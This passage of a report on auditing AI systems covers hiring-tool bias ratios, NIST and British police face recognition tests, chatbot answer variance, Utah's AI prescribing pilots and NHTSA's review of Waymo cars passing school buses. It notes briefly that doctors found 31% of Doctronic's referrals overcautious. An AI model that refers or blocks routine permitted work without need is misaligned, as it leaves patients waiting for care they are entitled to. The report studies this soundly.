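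The choice between these measures depends partly on why the proportions differ. If fewer women had the required licence, equal error rates may seem fair. If "qualified" means rated well by past managers, and those managers underrated women, the figure of 30 reflects their bias, and equal error rates would preserve it. Testers of face recognition can compare error rates between groups because they know who is in each picture, but auditors of hiring software seldom have an equally reliable record of who would have done the job well.

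### The case for a narrow test

An auditor can calculate the impact ratio without such a record, using a list of applicants, their groups and the tool's results. The calculation doesn't require access to the model or a theory of merit. A small employer can afford the test every year, and an official with no training in AI can check the arithmetic. The city agency had so few resources that it might not have read the results of a more ambitious test. The Barcelona audit required five years of records, the agency's cooperation and research funding from the EU, which is hard to imagine for thousands of employers a year.

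A uniform measure also limits the auditor's freedom to choose a flattering one. The New York auditors had some freedom over data and comparison groups, and the results included random scores and impossible ratios. Galdón-Clavell would prefer that organisations choose and justify their own methods and benchmarks, since what matters varies from one use to another, but employers with even more freedom could do worse.

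The main faults in New York's law are in how it applies the ratio. The city could require auditors to calculate the ratio at the cut-off each employer uses, on that employer's own applicants where there are enough of them, and to give a range that allows for sampling error and missing data. This would take only a little more arithmetic on records that employers mostly already hold. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend that employers register a compliant audit with the agency before using a tool, and that the agency publish all audits in one place. Officials could then see immediately which registered audits had expired.

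An employer could still avoid the law's requirements by deciding that the law doesn't cover its tool. To prevent that, the city would have to cover any software that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result.

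## Accuracy and variance tests of face recognition

Face recognition is easier to test than hiring software because testers can count its mistakes directly. The US standards agency NIST has run public face recognition tests for more than two decades. Vendors take part voluntarily, but governments can adapt NIST's method. Washington State requires vendors to open their software to independent tests. In December 2025, the British government published a similar test of a tool its police use.

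### How NIST runs its tests

A face recognition program turns each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. In one-to-one verification, it compares a person's face with a single stored photo, as at a passport gate. In one-to-many identification, it searches a collection of photos for the person in a picture.

According to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, vendors send NIST compiled programs, which it can run without seeing how they work. NIST tests each program on images the vendor has not seen and publishes the results under the vendor's name. One round of one-to-many tests used mugshots, profile views, webcam photos and uncontrolled "wild" images. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017), which covers one-to-one programs, NIST promised continuous updates as new algorithms and image sets arrived.

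NIST retests a vendor's face recognition software when the vendor submits a new version. Nothing requires a police force to stop using a version that NIST tested years ago or never tested.

### Two errors and one threshold

A false positive is a match between pictures of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person. The program only produces a score. According to slides by Grother of NIST, the system's owner sets the threshold above which a score counts as a match. A higher threshold gives fewer false positives and more false negatives.

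National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the British test, measured this trade-off for the police tool:

| Threshold | Misses per 1,000 searches for people who are in the database | False matches per 1,000 searches for people who are not in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 finds less than one extra person in a hundred and multiplies the false matches by twelve.

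To compare vendors fairly, NIST holds the false positive rate constant and compares miss rates. In a one-to-one test in early 2026, a program from Iris ID missed 1.08% of genuine pairs at a threshold that lets through one false match in a million. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that this put it 112th among more than 350 programs, and lists Paravision, Cloudwalk and Innovatrics among the leaders.

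IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in one-to-many search in August. The French company came first in every mugshot scenario, including a search among 12 million people, and made over 40% fewer errors on visa photos than its 2025 entry, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026). Two years earlier, a leading program from NEC already had a miss rate of 0.15%, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024).

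### Results by group

NIST also calculates both error rates for separate groups, whereas New York's impact ratios compare only how often a tool selects people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains the method for one-to-one programs. For false positives, NIST compares portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It uses one threshold for everyone, set to give 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. Five regions, five age groups and two sexes make 50 groups, and NIST publishes the ratio of the highest group's rate to the lowest group's.

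CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a vendor of face comparison software, cites a Federation of American Scientists figure for the top-performing system in March 2025. That system's false positive rate among women over 65 from West Africa was 358 times the rate among men from Eastern Europe between the ages of 35 and 50. Readers need the underlying rates to interpret this ratio, because even a rise between two low rates, such as from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 28,000, can be about 358-fold.

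False negatives depend heavily on the photograph. Poor lighting can hide the features of dark-skinned people, and a camera at a fixed height catches very tall or short people at an angle. A better camera will therefore reduce false negatives, but it won't remove the differences in false positives between groups. Those differences appear even in excellent photographs, for example because the vendor trained the program on too few faces from one group.

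In 2019, NIST published *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, its first large study of differences in performance between demographic groups. NIST reported that it ran nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people, and that most of the algorithms performed differently for different groups. Only the mugshots among these images came with a record of race. For the others, NIST used country of birth as a rough substitute and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

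### What five errors in 10,000 can prove

Accurate systems make so few errors that estimates of their error rates can be imprecise even in large tests. Suppose a system makes 5 errors in 10,000 independent trials, a rate of 0.05%. The approximate formula for a confidence interval works badly with so few errors, so a tester should use an exact method. The lower limit is the true rate at which 5 or more errors would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which 5 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval is about 0.016% to 0.117%, so the upper limit is about seven times the lower.

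A program that makes 10 errors in 10,000 trials is not clearly worse than one that makes 5. If both had the same true error rate, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 30% of the time.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even an accurate system can give mostly false alerts if the people it looks for are rare. Suppose that 100,000 people walk past a police camera that has a false alert rate of 1 in 10,000. Five of them are wanted, and the system recognises four. It also gives about 10 false alerts, so only about 4 of 14 alerts, or 29%, are right. If 50 people were wanted and the system recognised 40, the same software at the same threshold would be right in about 40 of 50 alerts, or 80%.

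Police can report very different error rates from the same results, depending on whether they count errors per face scanned or per alert. A five-month trial in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces and led to 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). That is about one incorrect alert per 153,000 faces, but if the 122 arrests were the only correct alerts, about 7% of alerts were wrong. The share of alerts that are wrong is the relevant figure for someone an officer has just stopped. A civil liberties group disputes how the police calculated their rate.

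### Washington's rule on independent tests

The Washington State Legislature's *Performance differences across subpopulations* (2020) requires public agencies that deploy face recognition to make their vendors provide a technical interface for "legitimate, independent, and reasonable tests" of accuracy and of unfair performance differences between groups, such as those defined by skin tone, sex, age or disability. If a test reveals a material unfair difference, the vendor has 90 days to develop and carry out a plan to reduce it.

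The rule gives outsiders black-box access without revealing the vendor's proprietary data. But it does not require anyone to run a test, sets no interval between tests, and gives no figure for a "material" difference. A companion section, the Washington State Legislature's *Testing* (2020), requires an agency to test a face recognition system in operational conditions before using it for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people, but not to repeat the test.

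### The British police test

British police use software from the German company Cognitec to search about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. They submit a picture from a security camera or phone, and the software lists the people in the database who look most similar. Police ran 291,341 such searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp.

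Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's measurement institute, to test the software. NPL mixed photos of 401 volunteers, mostly extras from acting agencies and young police cadets, with about 180,000 real custody photos balanced by sex and ethnic group. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

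| Group | False matches at threshold 0.80 | Correct person found at threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 4.0% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 86.9% |
| White | 0.04% | 91.3% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |

The false match rate for Black people differs greatly between women and men. The estimate for Black women is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 15%, but even the lower end is far above the rate for white women. At a match threshold of 0.85, the software made few false matches, and NPL considered the differences between groups too small to be statistically significant. At 0.90 it made no false matches, but it missed 13% of Black people and only 2% of Asian people.

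These searches can harm people whose photos are in the database, because the software may offer one of them as a suspect when the picture shows someone else. Who is falsely matched also depends on who the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated the false matches at a threshold of 0.70 if the pictures had the same ethnic and sex profile as people arrested in England and Wales. Black women made up about 1% of those arrests but would make up 9% of the top-ranked false matches. White men would still be the largest group of false matches, at 29%, because they made up 69% of arrests.

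### How the government responded

The Home Office received NPL's draft findings in March 2024, and ministers learned of the bias that October, according to *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026). The public learned of it in December 2025. Even the ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of it only the week before responding in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

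Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs ordered a higher match threshold after learning of the bias in September 2024. The share of searches that gave possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about the loss of leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month.

That drop is much larger than NPL's results on good photos would suggest. The lost matches must have been a mixture of wrong people and right people in poor photos, and the police could have estimated the proportions by following up a sample. The percentages alone cannot show whether the higher threshold hurt investigations or spared them false leads.

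The police and the Home Office refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold they use now. However, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that, at the police setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In NPL's results, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the false match rate for Black women is at least about 10%.

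The government's main defence was that a trained operator and an investigator check every match. It asked the police inspectorate to examine these checks. In November 2026 the inspectors reported that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and that a few had acted on a match inappropriately, according to Bot Mutiny. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but CaraComp notes that the inspectors also found gaps in the records, so some cases may have gone unnoticed.

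The Home Office has also bought replacement software from Idemia. NPL found a range of thresholds at which the software identified everyone correctly and made no false matches in any group, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. That is a large improvement, although a test with 3,914 searches, as in the Cognitec test, could produce no false matches even if the true rate were nearly 0.1%. Police can start using the new software in 2027, three years after the draft findings.

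In the Home Office announcement *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the government promised compulsory independent bias tests and a watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a force from using the technology, but did not say how often the tests must take place. A law with a fixed interval and a publication deadline would have prevented the long silence over the Cognitec results.

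### Test images and street images

NPL's volunteers mostly faced the camera, and their photos were sharp. The inspectors found that police sometimes submit pictures that are blurred or show several faces. Police Scotland searches the same database, but only 2% of its searches returned a possible match. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* attributes the low rate to poor images.

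An auditor could instead use pictures from solved cases, where other evidence later confirmed who was in them. Those cases probably include too many good pictures, because good pictures make a case easier to solve. A supervised trial in live use, like Utah's trials of prescribing software with real patients, avoids that bias but takes longer and exposes people to the system's mistakes.

### Training for a known test

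Keeping test photos secret stops vendors from training on them, but vendors can still submit many versions of their software and advertise the best result. Suppose a vendor enters ten versions, each with a true rate of 5 errors per 10,000 comparisons. If their errors are independent, the best-scoring version will typically make only two errors in a test of 10,000 comparisons. The vendor will appear to have cut its error rate by more than half, even though the software has not improved. A tester can prevent this by limiting the number of entries and checking the best-scoring version on fresh images.

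New images are expensive to collect, so testers reuse old ones. The Metropolitan Police collected the volunteers' photos in 2022 to test software from NEC. NPL used them again for the Cognitec test and for a test of a live system from Corsight, which it describes in National Physical Laboratory (2026). Washington's law makes reuse harder because a tester who finds an unfair difference must disclose the method and data so that the vendor can reproduce the result. The vendor needs this information to fix the fault, but it could use it to fix only the cases in the test, so the next auditor needs new images.

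### The version tested and the version used

Police used version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when the company was already selling version 5.9, which has a different algorithm. NIST had tested a third algorithm, from a series designed for other uses. A Cognitec representative quoted in Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* said the accuracy and bias of the algorithm NIST tested were somewhere between those of the other two. Anyone who relied on NIST's result would therefore have thought the police version was better than it was. The same software can also have a false match rate of 0% or 33%, depending on the threshold.

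Chatbots raise the same problem. In November 2026, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* described a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, including one in three of those from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which lets programmers send questions directly to the model. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web interface. If so, the missing safeguards explain little of Claude's result. Still, an auditor who wants to know what voters read should test the website or app that voters use.

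### How many times to ask a chatbot

A face recognition program normally gives the same score each time it compares the same two images. A chatbot usually chooses each word partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time, even if nobody has changed it. Because of this run-to-run variance, an auditor who asks each question only once cannot tell whether a wrong answer is typical or rare.

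Repeating the questions helps less than one might expect. If an auditor asks q questions r times each, the standard error of the overall error rate is

√(B/q + W/(qr)),

where B is the variance between questions and W is the average variance between answers to the same question. More repeats reduce only the second term.

Suppose a chatbot always gets 10% of questions wrong, gets another 8% wrong half the time, and always answers the rest correctly. Its overall error rate is 14%, the variance between questions (B) is about 0.10, and the variance within questions (W) is 0.02. If an auditor asks 200 questions once each, the 95% confidence interval is about ±4.8 percentage points. Asking each question ten times narrows the interval only to ±4.4 points. Asking 2,000 different questions once each also produces 2,000 answers, but narrows it to ±1.5 points.

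An auditor who wants the overall rate should mostly add questions rather than repeats. Asking each question five times is enough to identify most of the unstable ones, because a question the chatbot gets wrong half the time will be answered all right or all wrong only about 6% of the time.

Rare but dangerous answers need far more repeats. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error that occurs with probability p, the auditor needs

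n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

repeats. That is 29 for an error that occurs one time in 10, and 299 for one that occurs one time in 100. Few auditors can afford 299 repeats of every question, so they have to decide in advance which mistakes would do the most harm.

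## Controlled reliability trials of prescribing AI in Utah

Utah lets a few companies' AI systems prescribe to real patients for a limited time. The state aims to learn how patients fare when software treats them, which a benchmark score cannot show. Doctors check every prescription at first, and fewer later if the results are good.

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which the start-up Nolla Health uses AI for acne prescriptions (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). An earlier pilot by Doctronic, which has produced some results, only renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written.

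### A temporary exemption with conditions

Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can sign an agreement that relaxes a particular rule for one company and one product. The agency that enforces the rule must also sign. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agreement lasts up to 12 months and can be extended at most twice, by 12 months each time. The office can end it at any time for any reason.

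The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains such an exemption. The state's licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals, and not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the software decided. Privacy law and patients' right to sue remain in force.

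In return, Doctronic must follow the safety protocol it proposed and file monthly reports on how many requests the software accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed with it, and any complaints or harm. The office must by law audit companies while their agreements run, so the recurring audits last only as long as the exemption.

Before the state signs an agreement with a company, outside clinicians and technical experts review the company's proposal, and officials try out the product and look for ways to make it fail. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* also asks companies to publish quarterly reports that compare how often doctors disagree with the AI and how often they disagree with each other.

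### How the checks loosen

Nolla's patients are adults with mild to moderate acne. They fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles with a phone. In 10 to 15 minutes, the software produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription for a cream or gel from an approved list. Nolla described its three stages in a blog post, quoted in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). The table compares them with Doctronic's original plan:

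| | Nolla: new acne prescriptions | Doctronic: renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve each prescription before it goes out | First 100 patients, with two doctors per case | First 250 patients |
| Doctors review every case afterwards | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly | Next 1,000 patients |
| Doctors review a sample | 10% each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor | 5–10% each month |
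| Condition for moving on | 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events, and written state approval | Benchmarks such as agreement with doctors, with no figures in the agreement |

Nolla's first two stages last at least four and eight weeks, so sampling could begin in late December 2026 at the earliest.

The 95% target is a clear criterion, but 100 patients are too few to apply it precisely. If doctors would agree with the software in 92% of all cases, it has about an 18% chance of reaching 95 agreements in the first 100. If they would agree in 96% of cases, it has about a 21% chance of missing the target.

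Doctronic's original plan would have provided very few cases for most drugs, because it called for only 250 patients and its list contains about 190 drugs, from vitamin D to blood thinners. The office has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval. It also removed two drugs from the list, butalbital for headaches and flecainide for irregular heartbeat.

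### What a run without errors proves

Suppose that doctors review n prescriptions and find no errors. Rearranged, the formula for how often to repeat a chatbot question gives the highest error rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n.

Even if the first stage of 100 patients produced no errors, the true error rate could therefore still be about 3%. With no errors in 500 patients, it could still be 0.6%, or six wrong prescriptions in every 1,000.

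The final stage provides less information each week. If Nolla issued 200 prescriptions a week, a 10% sample would contain 20. If 2% of all prescriptions were wrong, the chance that a week's sample contained any error would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about one in three. Over four weeks, the sample would grow to 80 and the chance to 80%. By then, about 16 patients would have received wrong prescriptions, most of which no doctor would have reviewed.

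Serious reactions are rarer still. If one patient in 1,000 had one, the chance of seeing none would be 90% among the first 100 patients and 61% among 500. The condition of "zero serious adverse events" can stop a very dangerous product, but meeting it gives little evidence of whether a product is moderately dangerous.

The first stage also measures safety while patients are better protected than later patients will be. If a doctor blocks a harmful prescription recommended by the software, no adverse event occurs, but the blocked prescription still counts as a disagreement. The agreement rate is therefore a better guide than the number of adverse events to how the software will behave alone.

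### Harms that reviewers cannot see

More reviews would narrow these error bounds, but some harms would stay hidden even if doctors reviewed every prescription.

A doctor who checks the software's work mostly sees the information that the software collected, so both can make the same mistake and be counted as agreeing. For example, both may approve a dangerous combination of medicines if the patient forgets to mention one and the software does not ask, or both may miss a suspicious mole that the photographs do not show.

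Other harms take time to appear. A treatment may fail slowly, or a patient may stop using it and never return to the app. Nolla's weekly check-ins should catch some of these problems, but the results will not include patients who ignore the check-ins.

Errors can also be concentrated in a small group. If patients with very dark skin make up 5% of all patients and the software makes mistakes for 20% of them, those mistakes add only one percentage point to the overall error rate. A sample of 20 patients would include, on average, one with very dark skin. The office could require larger samples from groups where errors are more likely or more harmful.

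### First results from the renewal pilot

To renew a prescription through Doctronic, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software checks the details against a national prescription database. The patient then answers questions about the illness, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent test results, and the software either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

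In May 2026, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The software passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered this overcautious in 31% of them.

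For every 1,000 requests, these percentages give:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 720 |
| Reviewing doctor agreed | 655 |
| Reviewing doctor wanted more information | 65 |
| Software passed the case to a doctor | 280 |
| Doctor agreed that this was appropriate | 193 |
| Doctor thought it overcautious | 87 |

A second doctor then reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate. Neither doctor would have approved the other 3%, about 22 of the 720, on the information available.

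The 97% figure was calculated in a way that favors the software, because only disputed cases went to a second doctor and one approval was enough. A second doctor might have questioned some of the 655 undisputed cases. A fairer comparison is with how often doctors disagree with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other.

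The sample was small, and Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since started an independent evaluation. Its earlier status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disputed cases as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers found potential weaknesses when users tried to mislead the software, but the office judged that harm to typical users was unlikely.

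According to the same update, the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The pilot was still in its first phase in August 2026, so these results come from a period when a doctor checked every recommendation the software made.

Accounts of the next phase differ. Under the signed agreement, doctors review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare describes a 10% sample. If doctors reviewed 1,000 cases and found no errors, the highest plausible error rate would be about 0.3%. If they reviewed only 100 and found none, it would be about 3%.

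### What a randomised trial adds

Neither Utah pilot has a comparison group. If 80% of Nolla's patients have clearer skin after three months, nobody will know how many would have improved as much with a doctor's prescription, or with no treatment.

The Swedish MASAI trial shows how researchers can answer such a question. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women attending breast screening to one of two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays. In the other group, software first scored the X-rays from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

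| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Healthy women recalled for further tests | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group also did 44% fewer readings. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, covered cancers found between screenings. These matter because a cancer that appears soon after a clear result is often one that screening missed, whereas extra cancers found at screening might include slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm.

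The rate of cancers found between screenings was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. Because the upper limit was 18%, the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, but did not prove that it was better.

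Randomly assigning the women made the groups similar on average in age, family history, breast density and characteristics that nobody measured. The confidence interval accounts for any differences that remained by chance. If the researchers had instead compared 2022 with the years before AI, the result could have been due to new X-ray machines or a change in who attended.

The MASAI trial tested radiologists and software together. A radiologist made every decision, and the benefit depended on how much attention radiologists paid to the software's marks and how they divided the work. A clinic with less experienced staff might get a different result from the same software. MASAI is not evidence for using the software without a radiologist, just as Utah's first stages cannot prove what happens once doctors are less involved.

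Utah could randomly assign willing acne patients to the software or to an online doctor and compare the two groups' skin and side effects after three months. But for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in side effects from 2% to 4%, the trial would need about 1,140 patients in each group. Nolla's whole second stage covers fewer than half that number.

### When results go out of date

Any long trial of a fast-changing product will produce results about an older version. MASAI's researchers, for example, had to wait two years after the last screenings to count the cancers that appeared in that time. When they published, the software they had tested dated from 2021, and its maker was already selling newer versions.

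A change in patients can matter as much as a change in software. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, hopes to treat patients as young as 13, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Results from adults would not show whether the software's questions suit teenagers or whether teenagers answer them honestly.

Doctronic's agreement provides for continual improvement, including by training the software on clinical outcomes. It does not require the company to return to the first phase after an update. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found many of its referrals overcautious. This would spare some patients an unnecessary wait, but the 91% agreement rate would no longer apply, because the software would approve borderline cases that it now refers.

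Later sampling may be slow to reveal the effect of an update. Suppose that doctors review 80 prescriptions a month and that an update triples the error rate from 1% to 3%. If three errors in a month triggered an investigation, the review would trigger one in only 43% of months after the update. The same threshold would cause a false alarm in about 5% of months before the update. Temporarily returning to full review after each major update would catch the change much sooner.

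The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software as a device, can approve some updates in advance. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law lets it instead submit a "predetermined change control plan" for approval. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

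For example, a company might plan to retrain its breast-screening software on images from a new scanner. It could commit to releasing the new version only if the software finds at least 90% of the cancers in a fresh set of images and recalls no more healthy women than before. If the new version meets those conditions, the company can release it without asking permission again. If the version fails, or if the company wants a change outside the plan, the ordinary rules apply.

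A plan like this ties each update to a test, which the Doctronic agreement does not do. But the plan covers only changes the company makes, so it will not detect a gradual decline in performance when hospitals buy different equipment or the mix of patients changes. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including which signs of decline should trigger a new evaluation. The request created no new duties for manufacturers.

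Utah's agreements relax only state rules. They do not affect the FDA's powers, so a company whose software counts as a medical device still has to comply with federal law.

### Objections from doctors

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, signed a letter asking the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the software was in use. They argued that renewing a prescription is a medical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects or stop a drug that no longer works. Without that reassessment, they said, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

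The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a doctor was still checking every renewal, that the software had to ask about side effects and effectiveness, and that patients had to see a doctor at regular intervals. Practising specialists had also reviewed the plan before launch. These were good reasons not to stop the first phase, but they did not settle the board's main concern, which was whether the later phases would be safe.

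The objection depends partly on what the software replaces. Doctronic says in its proposal that doctors often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, structured questions could be more thorough than current practice. But a patient's regular doctor may have a full medical record to consult. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether renewals should depend on access to that record, and the state later listed stricter records requirements among its changes to the pilot.

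Associations of doctors and pharmacists objected more broadly that AI "should NOT be making care decisions", according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, took a middle position. She said the idea deserved analysis rather than outright dismissal, because many patients struggle to reach or pay for a doctor and many long-term prescriptions change little.

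According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Mello objected that there was little information on performance and no plan for an independent evaluation, and that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm. She also warned that patients who skip a visit lose a chance for preventive care.

The state has since acted on several of these points. It arranged the independent evaluation and had the terms clarified. Nolla's contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), forbids the company from excluding liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the software's output. Companies must also insure themselves against such claims or set aside their own funds to cover them. Mello is now on the state's list of healthcare AI advisers.

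Responsibility is still less clear than the office suggests. Doctronic's agreement shields the named prescriber from discipline under several licensing standards, although the office's website says that the standards for the responsible doctors are "untouched". An injured patient can still sue, but the licensing division has given up part of its power to discipline a doctor who signs without checking.

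Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a company expands or alters an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool first received. Doctronic hopes to add more drugs, Fadul sees promise in AI for urinary infections and influenza, and the state has asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. The office replies that each agreement covers one product and a defined set of tasks, and that any change to the protocol needs written approval. This requirement protects patients only if officials ask for new evidence before approving each change.

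Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, wants common standards for deciding when an AI system is ready to practise, like those used to license doctors. Utah is considering a similar approach. One of the long-term models in its slides combines federal evaluation of the software with a "digital residency", a supervised period named after new doctors' hospital training. The licensing division would continue to oversee the software afterwards.

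## Review of repeated errors by driverless cars

Utah's officials planned their checks before the software treated anyone. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, mostly works from past incidents and does not approve driverless cars before they go on the road. It collects reports of individual incidents, looks for a common fault, and can make the company fix it in every car. One of its current cases concerns robotaxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, that drove past school buses while children were getting on or off.

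### From a crash report to a recall

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named companies to report crashes in which an automated system was driving at the time or in the 30 seconds before. It covers driverless systems and driver assistance that steers and brakes while a person supervises, though companies have fewer duties for driver assistance.

| Result of the crash | Driverless system | Driver assistance | Deadline after the company learns of it |
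|---|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital | Report | Report | 5 days |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report | Report | 5 days |
| An airbag opens | Report | Report | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Report | No report | 5 days |
| Property damage probably above $1,000 | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |

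These thresholds took effect in June 2025. Before that, companies had one day to report a serious crash, and makers of driver-assistance systems also had to report crashes after which their car needed towing. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the change as a step backwards. In 2026 NHTSA proposed to extend and modify the data collection, with comments due by 25 June. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, a summary of the proposal, lists the same main triggers for a report.

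A company has to report a crash even if it has only read about it in a newspaper and has not verified it. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company can ask it to withhold the software version, the narrative, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Outsiders would need those details to judge whether two crashes had the same cause.

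NHTSA also uses complaints, news stories and letters from local officials. If it suspects a defect, it opens a preliminary evaluation and demands data from the company. The company usually then recalls the product voluntarily, although NHTSA can order a recall. A software recall can be just a remote update. If problems continue, NHTSA can open a "recall query" to check whether the fix worked.

The reporting order works well for visible harm. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation.

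### How a school district found the pattern

The order does not require a report when a car illegally passes a school bus without crashing. NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report about a Waymo that drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, close to children getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the preliminary evaluation on 17 October, lists that one incident and no reports from the manufacturer. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought there had very likely been others.

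The news from Atlanta led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its bus cameras. Its drivers had reported nothing, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The cameras had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from Austin ISD to Waymo, put the average at 1.5 a week. One car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

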